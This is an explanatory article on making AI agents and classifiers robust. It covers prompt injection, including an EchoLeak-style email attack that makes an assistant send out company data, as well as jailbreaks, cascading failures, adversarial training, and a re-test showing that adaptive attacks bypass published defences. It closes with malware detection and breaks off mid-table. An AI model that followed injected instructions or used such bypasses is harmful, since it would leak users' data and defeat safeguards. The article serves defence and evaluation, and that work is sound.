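# How AI systems withstand new attacks and keep failures from spreading

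## Basic terms: attacks, safeguards and cascading failure

Security researchers try to make AI systems withstand attacks that the designers did not foresee. They also try to keep a failure in one part of a system from bringing down other parts, whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it. Both problems arise even in everyday tools such as an AI office assistant.

Suppose a company uses an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's documents, drafts replies and books meetings. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model only produces text. When its output contains a request in a set format, such as one to send an email, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop makes the assistant an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools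 to take actions such as running code or sending email. The assistant also saves notes to a memory that it consults in later sessions. It passes invoices to a second agent, which prepares payments, and technical complaints to a third, which can restart servers. Agents that pass work and messages to one another form a *multi-agent system*.

### Where an attack can enter

An attacker can target the office agent before anyone switches it on. Planting text in a model's training data can change how the model behaves. Attacks can also come through the model files and the software packages around them, since most companies download these rather than write them, and a hostile file can run its own code on the machine that loads it. Once the agent is running, attacks can also arrive in what the user types, in the emails and documents the agent retrieves, and in messages from other agents. *With Great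 Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists tampering with those messages as a separate risk, in which an attacker intercepts, changes or replays messages between agents over a poorly secured channel.

Memory can give a brief exposure to false information a lasting effect. A false note that enters the office agent's memory on Monday can steer its work on Friday, even if the user has since deleted the email that carried it. The same framework counts a memory as poisoned whether someone corrupted it on purpose or by accident. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents as they work, adds that poisoned memory is exceptionally hard to detect because the false entry exists only in one user's sessions rather than in a shared knowledge base.

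Attackers can also combine these openings. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sorts the security failures of open agent systems into nine classes and notes that one incident may involve several. For example, a company might install a hostile plug-in that feeds hidden instructions to the agent, and the agent then gains access that nobody granted it.

### Kinds of attack, and how to test against them

Whether the office agent is secure depends on who is attacking it. A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can change, and it is the standard for judging a defence. One threat model for the office agent is an outsider who can email the company, knows which language model the agent uses but not which safeguards, and wants the customer list. A defence that works against this outsider may fail against an employee who can edit the agent's memory. *Adversarial Machine Learning*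 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes attackers in much the same way. According to the OECD's summary, NIST considers which property of the system the attacker seeks to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), what capabilities and access the attacker has, and how much the attacker knows about the learning process.

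An *adversarial input* is an input that someone crafts to make a model err. It might be an image that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice, or a fraudulent invoice that its sender rewords until it gets past a spam detector.

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all reach the office agent's model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. *Prompt injection* exploits this weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in content that the agent will read, intending them to override the user's request. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which an outsider sends the company an email with concealed instructions. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it instead compiles earlier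 emails and attachments and sends them out of the company. The employee has not clicked on anything suspicious, and the assistant has used only the permissions that the employee already had.

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. An employee who coaxes the office agent into writing a phishing email has jailbroken it. Sotiropoulos's slides and the NIST taxonomy also include "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker addresses the model without going through an email or a web page. Here, "prompt injection" covers only instructions hidden in content, because the two attacks have different victims and call for different defences.

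The value of testing a defence depends on how the attacks are chosen. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of old attacks and records the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In an adaptive test, the tester uses *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The two tests can give very different results. If a filter stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a list, its attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers which attack got through can keep sending it and variations on it. A static score is therefore best read as a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

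An adaptive attack can be of a known type. An *unseen attack* is of a type that nobody used to build or train the defence, and it may well come from someone who doesn't know the defence exists. Even without a new attack, a detector can lose accuracy through *concept drift*, a change over time in the data a model receives that makes its training data out of date. If a company changes its invoicing software, for example, a fraud detector trained on last year's invoices may start to flag legitimate ones.

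### Three relations between malware and AI

Malware, software written to do harm, relates to AI in three ways that are easy to confuse. In the most familiar, a model must detect the malware. The company's mail scanner might use a trained classifier to examine attachments, and the hard part is recognising harmful programs unlike any in its training data.

Malware can also enter through an AI system's own components. In March 2026 someone placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a software package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach their language models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the compromised package was available for three hours on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times, though fewer machines may have run the code. A better classifier for email attachments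 would have done little to protect a company whose agent installed this update.

Some malware calls a language model while it runs to get commands or new code, instead of carrying them all in its own file. This can leave less on the disk for a scanner to recognise. But the malware has to reach the model, and if it does so over a network, defenders can look for the traffic.

### Where a safeguard can sit

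A *guardrail* is any safeguard that checks, limits or blocks what an AI system takes in, puts out or does. A *filter* is a guardrail that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. The company can put one filter on the office agent's incoming mail and another on its drafts, and it can check training data and model files before using them. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, or use *representation rerouting*, which is training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content.

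Other guardrails apply to tools, memory and interactions between agents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, pairs each hazard with countermeasures. It lists three for tool misuse: access control, human approval and "least privilege", the rule that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. For poisoned memory, it lists authenticating and validating what the agent stores. For agents that collude, it proposes isolation, signed messages and "quorum" checks, though it marks the quorum checks as future work.

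A guardrail's position determines what information it can use. A filter on incoming mail has access to a message's text but not to what the agent will later do with it, so it has to detect the attack from the text. A limit on the email tool can block every message to an outside address without having to detect an attack. This makes the limit much harder to evade, but it also blocks the legitimate email that the company bought the agent to send.

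### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious items are rare, most alarms from a filter or malware detector can be false, even if it flags only a small share of harmless items. Suppose the company scans 1,000,000 emails and files, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious items and has a *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless items that it flags, of 0.5%. The detector finds 90 malicious items, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 5,090 alarms, or 1.8%, are real.

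In general, if $p$ is the share of items that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is one in ten thousand, the term with $f$ is far larger than the others. Perfect detection would barely help, because only 100 of 5,100 alarms would be real, just under 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth, 0.05%, would raise the real share to about 15%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless items.

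The same formula explains why laboratory results can mislead. On a test set in which half of the items are malicious, more than 99% of this detector's alarms would be real. The same detector would have a lower share of real alarms where malicious items are rarer.

At two minutes each, 5,090 alarms would take a human reviewer about 170 hours, and the NVIDIA framework lists overloaded and tired reviewers as a hazard. The company could let software respond automatically, but then false alarms can trigger harmful responses. Sotiropoulos gives a hypothetical case in which agents defend a network. A detection agent misclassifies harmless traffic as the start of a coordinated attack. Other agents treat the alert as authoritative and follow their standing procedures, which isolate parts of the network and shut down services, causing an outage even though there was no attack.

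### Cascading and common-cause failure

The network example is a *cascading failure*, in which one component's fault causes others to fail in turn. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released a list of ten security risks for agents. Cascading failures are eighth, under the code ASI08. In his OWASP slides, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, says they occur when "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents" and chained autonomous actions amplify the harm. The slide is labelled "Release Candidate", but the security company Palo Alto Networks repeats the sentence unchanged in its *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide*, written after the list came out. SC Media paraphrases OWASP as saying that an initial defect grows into system-wide impact, with visible symptoms such as rapid propagation and spread from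 one customer's systems to another's.

The cascading failures category was initially based more on expert judgement than on recorded cases. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), attaches a named incident to six of the ten risks, but not to cascading failures. Sotiropoulos's slide on cascading failures does not explain the mechanism well either, because its account of how they happen is nearly word for word the same as the one on his slide about poisoned memory, probably due to a copying error.

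Later writers apply the category more broadly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures with 451 records within OWASP's scope, applies the code when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a whole fleet. It allows several codes per record and treats them as an index of mechanisms, so a count of ASI08 entries would not measure how risky cascades are. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of a widely used open-source agent, goes further and includes a flaw that spreads through the planning, memory and execution of a single agent. The wider usage makes sense because the mechanism is similar. An agent bases each step on its earlier steps, as *SoK* explains, so an early error becomes part of the input to every later step. If the office agent invents a supplier's name and then searches for it, the search may return passages that happen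 to fit, and the agent becomes more confident in its mistake. A "component" in the definition can therefore be a memory or a planning step as well as a whole agent.

A *common-cause failure* can look like a cascading failure from outside. Several components fail at the same time because they share a weakness, without one causing the next to fail. For example, the office agent and the payment agent might run on the same language model and each receive a copy of the same malicious email. If the email fools both, that is a common-cause failure. If only the office agent reads the email, and it then passes false bank details to the payment agent, the failure has cascaded. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether cutting the connection between the agents would have protected the payment agent. It would have blocked the false bank details, but not an email that the payment agent received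 directly.

Layered defences also protect less when their failures share a common cause. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent. If both rely on the same model and the same wording fools it, together they still miss one in ten. The remedy is to use diverse filters, such as ones that different teams have built on different models. Real incidents can involve both common-cause and cascading failures. The LiteLLM backdoor exposed many agent frameworks at once through a shared package, and each compromised agent could then have passed bad output to others.

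The remedy for a cascade is to cut connections in time. Software engineers and stock exchanges use the term *circuit breaker* for a mechanism that cuts a connection or halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. In the office system, a circuit breaker might stop all payments once the payment agent has prepared more than a set number in an hour. Representation rerouting is a training method that its developers also call "circuit breakers", but it works inside a single model and cuts no connection between components. From here on, "circuit breaker" refers only to the mechanism with a limit, and the training method is called representation rerouting.

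## Training and testing against attacks not seen before

Much of what researchers know about unseen attacks comes from image classifiers, where it is easy to measure how far an attacker has changed an input. The standard defence there is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as two halves of one problem, usually written as

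$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker picks whichever change $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ raises the loss most. The developer picks the parameters that minimise the average loss under these worst changes. $S$ usually contains every change that moves no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$, which researchers call an $L_\infty$ limit. An $L_2$ limit instead restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

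Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so developers approximate it by running an attack. The simplest attack moves the image one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, moving the image back into $S$ whenever a step takes it outside, and usually finds a change that raises the loss more.

### One training step, and what it leaves unprotected

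Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models this way on photographs from 100 classes. For each photograph in a batch of 256, the software picks a random wrong label, such as "teapot" for a dog, and a random distortion size between zero and the maximum. It then changes the image in ten small steps, each of which raises the probability that the current model gives to "teapot". Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of "dog" on the distorted image. The next batch needs new attacks because the model has changed. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so this training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training.

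The formula has no term for images outside $S$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, and an attacker warps a photograph so that a dark edge moves two pixels across a white background. Some colour values change by 200 or more. A person would barely notice, but the warped image is far outside $S$. Training did not push the model to label it correctly, though it may still do so as a by-product. Even inside $S$, the model has trained only on changes that the training attack could find. Kang and colleagues therefore tested their models with 200 attack steps instead of ten.

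### Measuring robustness to unseen attacks

Kang and colleagues proposed a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) to measure how much protection carries over. For an attack $A$, it compares the accuracy of a model $M$ with that of models whose developers knew about the attack and trained against it:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

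The numerator adds up the model's accuracy at six distortion sizes. The denominator adds up the ATA (adversarial training accuracy), which is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at each size. For an attack called Elastic, which warps the image, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. A hypothetical model that scores 80, 70, 45, 20, 5 and 1 at the same sizes has a total of 221, so its UAR is 100 × 221 / 402.3, or about 55. Testing it at only the two smallest sizes would give a score of about 89 and suggest that it resists warping quite well.

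A UAR of 100 means that the model does as well against an attack as one that trained on it, though the attack can still succeed. For Elastic, this means an accuracy that averages 67% and falls to 22.5% at the largest size. A UAR of 100 is still a demanding target for a developer who has never seen the attack.

The overall score is the average UAR over six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. One is Elastic, another limits the sum of all changes to the image ($L_1$), and a third alters the image's compressed JPEG form. The other three cover the image with fog, snowflakes or textured noise, each optimised to cause errors. The results below are for models trained on $L_\infty$ distortions, $L_2$ distortions or both.

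| Training attack and maximum size | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR against $L_\infty$ | Mean UAR, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$, 16, and $L_2$, 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on small $L_\infty$ changes tripled the model's score against unseen attacks, so some protection does carry over. But as the maximum size of those changes rose from 4 to 16, the model got better against $L_\infty$ attacks and worse against the unseen ones. A tester who used only $L_\infty$ attacks, as most did at the time, would have picked the model that was weaker against unseen attacks. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of an early version of this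 work, reports the same reversal between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks. The carry-over can also be uneven. One model trained on warped images scored 91 against warping but only 31 against $L_\infty$ changes.

AugMix, which trains a model on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, also raised the mean score, from 13.2 to 23.2, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. That is still less than half the score achieved by $L_2$ training. *Position* (2024), a paper on open problems in this field, describes a later test set by Kaufmann and colleagues with 18 attacks. It also reports that stronger regularisation, which penalises a model for reacting sharply to small changes, improves robustness to unseen attacks but reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The paper adds that when a defence resists one attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will resist.

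### Training against several attacks at once

A developer can train on several attacks at once by giving each attack its own allowed set, distorting every image in each of these ways and training on whichever version causes the highest loss. Kang and colleagues tried this and gained little, as the last row of the table shows. Combining $L_\infty$ with $L_2$ took twice the computation of $L_2$ training alone and raised the best mean score from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining $L_\infty$ with warping did harm. At the largest sizes, the jointly trained model scored 43 against warping, while a model trained only on warping scored 91.

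A model's measured robustness to several attacks also depends on how the tester combines the results. Suppose the model keeps 70% accuracy under one attack, 60% under another and 20% under a third. Its average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker free to choose will use the third, so its worst-case accuracy is 20%. Worst-case accuracy can be even lower if the attacker can choose a different attack for each image, because the model may classify an image correctly under the third attack but not under the first.

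Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, measured this on ten published models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Compared with accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks alone, accuracy was on average 12.3 percentage points lower for the mean over several kinds of attack and 23.5 points lower for the worst kind, so the gap between average and worst-case robustness was 11.2 points. The abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points, but the results section shows that 23.5 is the drop from $L_\infty$ to worst-case accuracy. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the size of such a gap depends on how strong the tester makes each attack. Still, the direction is as expected from Kang and colleagues' results, since these models had trained on $L_\infty$ changes and $L_1$ attacks hurt them most.

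Talluri also cites a larger benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, which is possible because an attacker steers the model towards wrong answers. Dai and colleagues later developed a way to train a model on new attacks as they become known while preserving its resistance to old ones. This shortens the time a new attack works, but somebody still has to discover the attack before the model can learn from it.

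### Certificates

All of these results come from trying attacks, so a better attack could overturn them. *Randomised smoothing*, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, instead gives a mathematical guarantee. To classify an image, the software makes many copies and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. The model then labels each copy, and the software returns the most common label.

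Suppose the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes. If an attacker changes the image by $\delta$, the noisy copies of the changed image still overlap heavily with those of the original. It follows that the label's share cannot fall below $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the $L_2$ size of the change. The share stays above one half, and the label therefore stays the same, as long as the change is smaller than

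$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$R$ is the *certified radius*. If colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the winning label gets 90% of the votes, $R$ is 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of about 3 levels out of 255 to every colour value at once. No attack within the radius can change the label, including attacks not yet invented.

The software can only estimate $p$ from a sample of votes, which limits the radius. Talluri's framework uses up to 1,000 noisy copies and allows a chance of error as low as one in a thousand. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, the software can establish only that $p$ is at least 99.3%, so $R$ cannot exceed about 1.23 at this noise level. With 100 copies, the maximum is 0.75. More noise would raise the maximum but make the images harder to recognise.

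The certificate covers only changes of limited $L_2$ size, and the fog or warping in Kang and colleagues' tests can easily be larger. It also guarantees only that the label will not change, even if the label is wrong, as when the model mistakes a dog for a teapot. The guarantee applies to the whole voting procedure, not the model alone, and it assumes that the software is correct. Talluri notes that a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Text is harder still, because small changes are not the main danger. An attacker who emails the office agent can write anything, so a guarantee about emails that differ by a few words from a harmless one would rule out very few attacks.

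### How robust image models are

The paper *RobustBench* introduced a public leaderboard of the same name that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks. The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, so that developers do not simply tailor defences to the fixed set. In a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, included in Carlini's *Initial Query*, the top model labelled 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and 71.07% of attacked ones, after training with 50 million extra synthetic images. In 2026 Talluri tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, and none scored higher than 71.07%. He did not test every entry, so the current leader may well score higher.

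This is progress, because an undefended model gets almost nothing right under such attacks. But the attack still raises the error rate from about 7% to 29%, even though the pictures are small, there are only ten possible answers, and the attack uses the one type of change that the models trained for.

The leaderboard exists because developers' own tests had overstated how robust their defences were. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences in 2020, in all but one case they found lower accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten points. A common reason was *gradient masking*. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss, and some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. The attack then fails to find inputs that fool the model, and the tester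 wrongly concludes that the model is robust.

### The re-test of 12 language-model defences

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported the same problem in language models. The researchers re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had claimed attack success rates near zero. The developers had mostly tested with fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks that took no account of the defence. The re-test used human attackers and automated methods that learn from each failed attempt.

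Eight of the 12 defences protect agents from prompt injection, and the researchers tested these on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The attacker had up to 800 attempts per scenario, so each adaptive rate below is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, not the share of attempts that worked. The table leaves out Meta SecAlign because it is itself a model and cannot be added to another.

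| Defence | Fixed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
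| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the text the model receives, MELON compares two runs of the agent, and the other four are filters. Meta SecAlign, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, went from a reported 2% to 96%.

The other four defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and 100% of the time against representation rerouting and against StruQ, another trained defence. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test phrase to detect injected instructions, the attacker redirected the model to a different task every time, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy.

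When GPT-5 Mini had no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 0% of scenarios, while adaptive attacks succeeded in 75%.

GPT-5 Mini with any of these defences would get a perfect score on the fixed list, even if the defence contributed nothing. The results also depend on the model more than the headline result suggests. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time against every defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their success rate on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, though they did not show this. Both models date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

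With Protect AI or PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%, largely because the filters flagged harmless content. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on Gemini, but that may be partly because it blocks so much.

Knowing how the defence works helped the attacker less than one might expect. The automated search against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no knowledge of how MELON works and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge.

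The failure of the trained defences is consistent with the formula for adversarial training. The formula's inner maximum requires developers to generate new attacks against the model as it changes, but the developers of these defences trained on attacks they had generated in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that in image models, only training on newly generated attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the attacks it covers.

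### People against automated attacks

The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. People beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

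Most individual attempts failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%, but at least one did succeed. Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 99.3%, and real attackers improve as they go.

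A successful attack proves that a defence can fail under the conditions of the test, but a defence that withstands every attack tried may still fail against a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that testers should try as hard as they can to break a defence and, if they don't succeed, should report only that they failed to break it. Automated attacks sometimes got high scores from the grading software without achieving the attacker's goal, so the researchers manually checked the attacks it counted as successful.

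The re-test left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for equally demanding tests of defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. Its protocol gives the attacker full knowledge of the rules and records how much useful work the agent still completes.

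### Does raising the attacker's cost count?

Some defences slow a determined attacker without stopping him. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not count these as robust. It assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, as is standard in security, because its aim is to find out whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. The paper accepts that encryption also depends on how much computation an attack needs. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can muster, so a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours is not comparable. The paper does grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

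Two papers from 2026 argue for measuring the resources an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* counts the computation. In one common attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the input, and each rewrite takes about $2N_AL_A$ arithmetic operations, where $N_A$ is the number of parameters in the attacker's model and $L_A$ is the length of the text in tokens, or word pieces. With a model of 7 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens, that is 14 trillion operations. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish 800 rewrites in under two minutes. The rewriting is therefore hardly an obstacle, though the attacker also needs responses from the target, which add to the total.

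*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts calls to the target instead, because each call gives the defender another chance to notice the attack and step in. The re-test's data show why this could matter. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON lowered the adaptive success rate only from 75% to 71%, but it raised the median number of attempts before a first success from 58 to 110. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of making 58 attempts unnoticed, but only a 0.4% chance of making 110.

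The argument holds only if the defender can see the attempts. Someone who wants to attack the office agent may be able to set up the same model and defence on his own account, practise there, and then send the company a single email that works. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, or share a successful attack with others, who can then use it with almost no effort. A monitor that catches 5% of attempts is useful only if it raises few enough false alarms that the defender can still find the real attempts among them.

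The survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on the success rate. Two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses, and one may not work reliably when repeated. The survey proposes reporting several measures side by side.

Every adaptive test limits the attacker's attempts. The re-test allowed 800, though its search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a newer defence against prompt injection, gives its attacker a description of the defence and 200 attempts per scenario. A low success rate in such a test means that the defence held for that many attempts by that kind of attacker. That may be enough for a service that can suspend an account after 20 suspicious requests, provided that one success does limited harm, but not for an agent that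 can send out the customer list in response to a single email.

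## Detecting malware that a model has never seen

A malware detector has to classify programs that did not exist during its training. Antivirus products have long used signatures, which are patterns from known malicious files, but a signature cannot match a program that nobody has analysed yet. A learned detector instead uses many general properties of a file to estimate how likely it is to be malicious. This works only if new malware resembles old malware in ways that the detector measures.

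### One file's path through a detector

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3,238,315 files for training and testing such detectors, along with a simple baseline detector. Suppose the office agent's company uses this baseline in its mail scanner, and an email arrives with an attached Windows program that the sender describes as an invoice viewer.

The scanner reads the file without running it and turns it into 2,568 numbers, called features. Some are general, such as the file's size and how random its bytes look. Others record whether the file contains text such as web addresses, or whether its author signed it with a self-made certificate. Another 88 record errors and warnings produced when software tries to parse the file, because malicious programs are often malformed.

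These numbers go through 500 decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the file is larger than two megabytes. The tests lead to one of up to 64 end points, each of which holds a positive or negative number. In training, the software builds the trees one after another, and each new tree reduces the errors that the earlier ones left. For a file $x$, the detector adds up the numbers $t_k(x)$ from all the trees and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

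$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_{k=1}^{500}t_k(x)}}$$

If the invoice viewer's total is 2.6, its score is 0.93. The scanner blocks any file that scores above a threshold, which the developer usually sets by scoring many harmless files and finding the value that only a small share of them exceed. If 1% of harmless files score above 0.80 and the developer accepts that false alarm rate, the threshold is 0.80 and the scanner blocks the invoice viewer.

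At a false alarm rate of 1%, the baseline caught 94.48% of the malware in a test set of 303,000 malicious files and as many harmless ones. It missed about 16,700 malicious files and raised 3,030 false alarms.

### Why the test files must be newer

Joyce and colleagues collected the files over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. They trained the baseline detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. A random split could have put a December version of some malware in the training set and the October version in the test set. The detector's score would then have been too high, because a detector in real use can't train on files that don't exist yet.

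Splitting by date requires reliable dates, and a program's own timestamp can be false. Joyce and colleagues used the day someone first submitted each file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) used the programs' own timestamps and dropped about 10% of the files because their timestamps didn't fit the submission dates.

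The labels also came from VirusTotal. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did when VirusTotal scanned it again at least 30 days after its first submission. Joyce and colleagues discarded everything in between. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the files that are hardest to judge, so the baseline would probably do worse on a company's real mail.

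### Drift, evasion and programs that must still run

Malware changes over time for several reasons. Kalný and colleagues describe families of malware (groups of programs that share code) whose developers fix bugs, add functions or move to a newer compiler. Entirely new families also appear. These changes cause concept drift, even if none of the developers has thought about a particular detector. In *evasion*, by contrast, an attacker alters a program to get it past a detector.

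Drift and evasion overlap, since malware writers who disguise their programs to avoid antivirus products in general also change what the average malicious file looks like. But they need different tests, because a developer can measure drift by waiting for new files, while measuring evasion requires someone to attack the detector. Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, used an automated tool to generate evasive variants of six malware families as a substitute for natural evolution. Their method recognised the changed families with 92.08% accuracy, but this is better evidence about evasion than about drift.

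Evading a malware detector is harder in one way than fooling an image classifier. An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph and still have a photograph, but changing arbitrary bytes of a program will probably make it crash. The attacker can therefore use only changes that preserve what the program does. These changes do not have to be small, though, because nobody looks at a program's bytes the way a person looks at a photograph.

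The limits used for images are a poor fit for malware. A limit on how far each feature may change allows combinations of values that no working program could have, because many features depend on one another. It also rules out large changes that an attacker could easily make, such as adding a megabyte of unused data.

### New families, evasive files and two measures of success

Joyce and colleagues tested the baseline on two groups of difficult files. The first group contained 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data. The second, a "challenge" set, contained 6,315 files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that enough products flagged later for the files to count as malicious. In each test, they mixed the malicious files with the same 303,000 harmless ones.

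They reported two measures, both of which cover every possible threshold. The *ROC AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The *PR AUC* depends on precision, the share of alarms that are real. As the developer lowers the threshold, the detector catches more malware but usually also raises more false alarms. The PR AUC is the average precision over all detection rates $r$ from 0 to 1:

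$$\mathrm{PR\ AUC}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{precision}(r)\,dr$$

| Malicious files in the test | Share of files that are malicious | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
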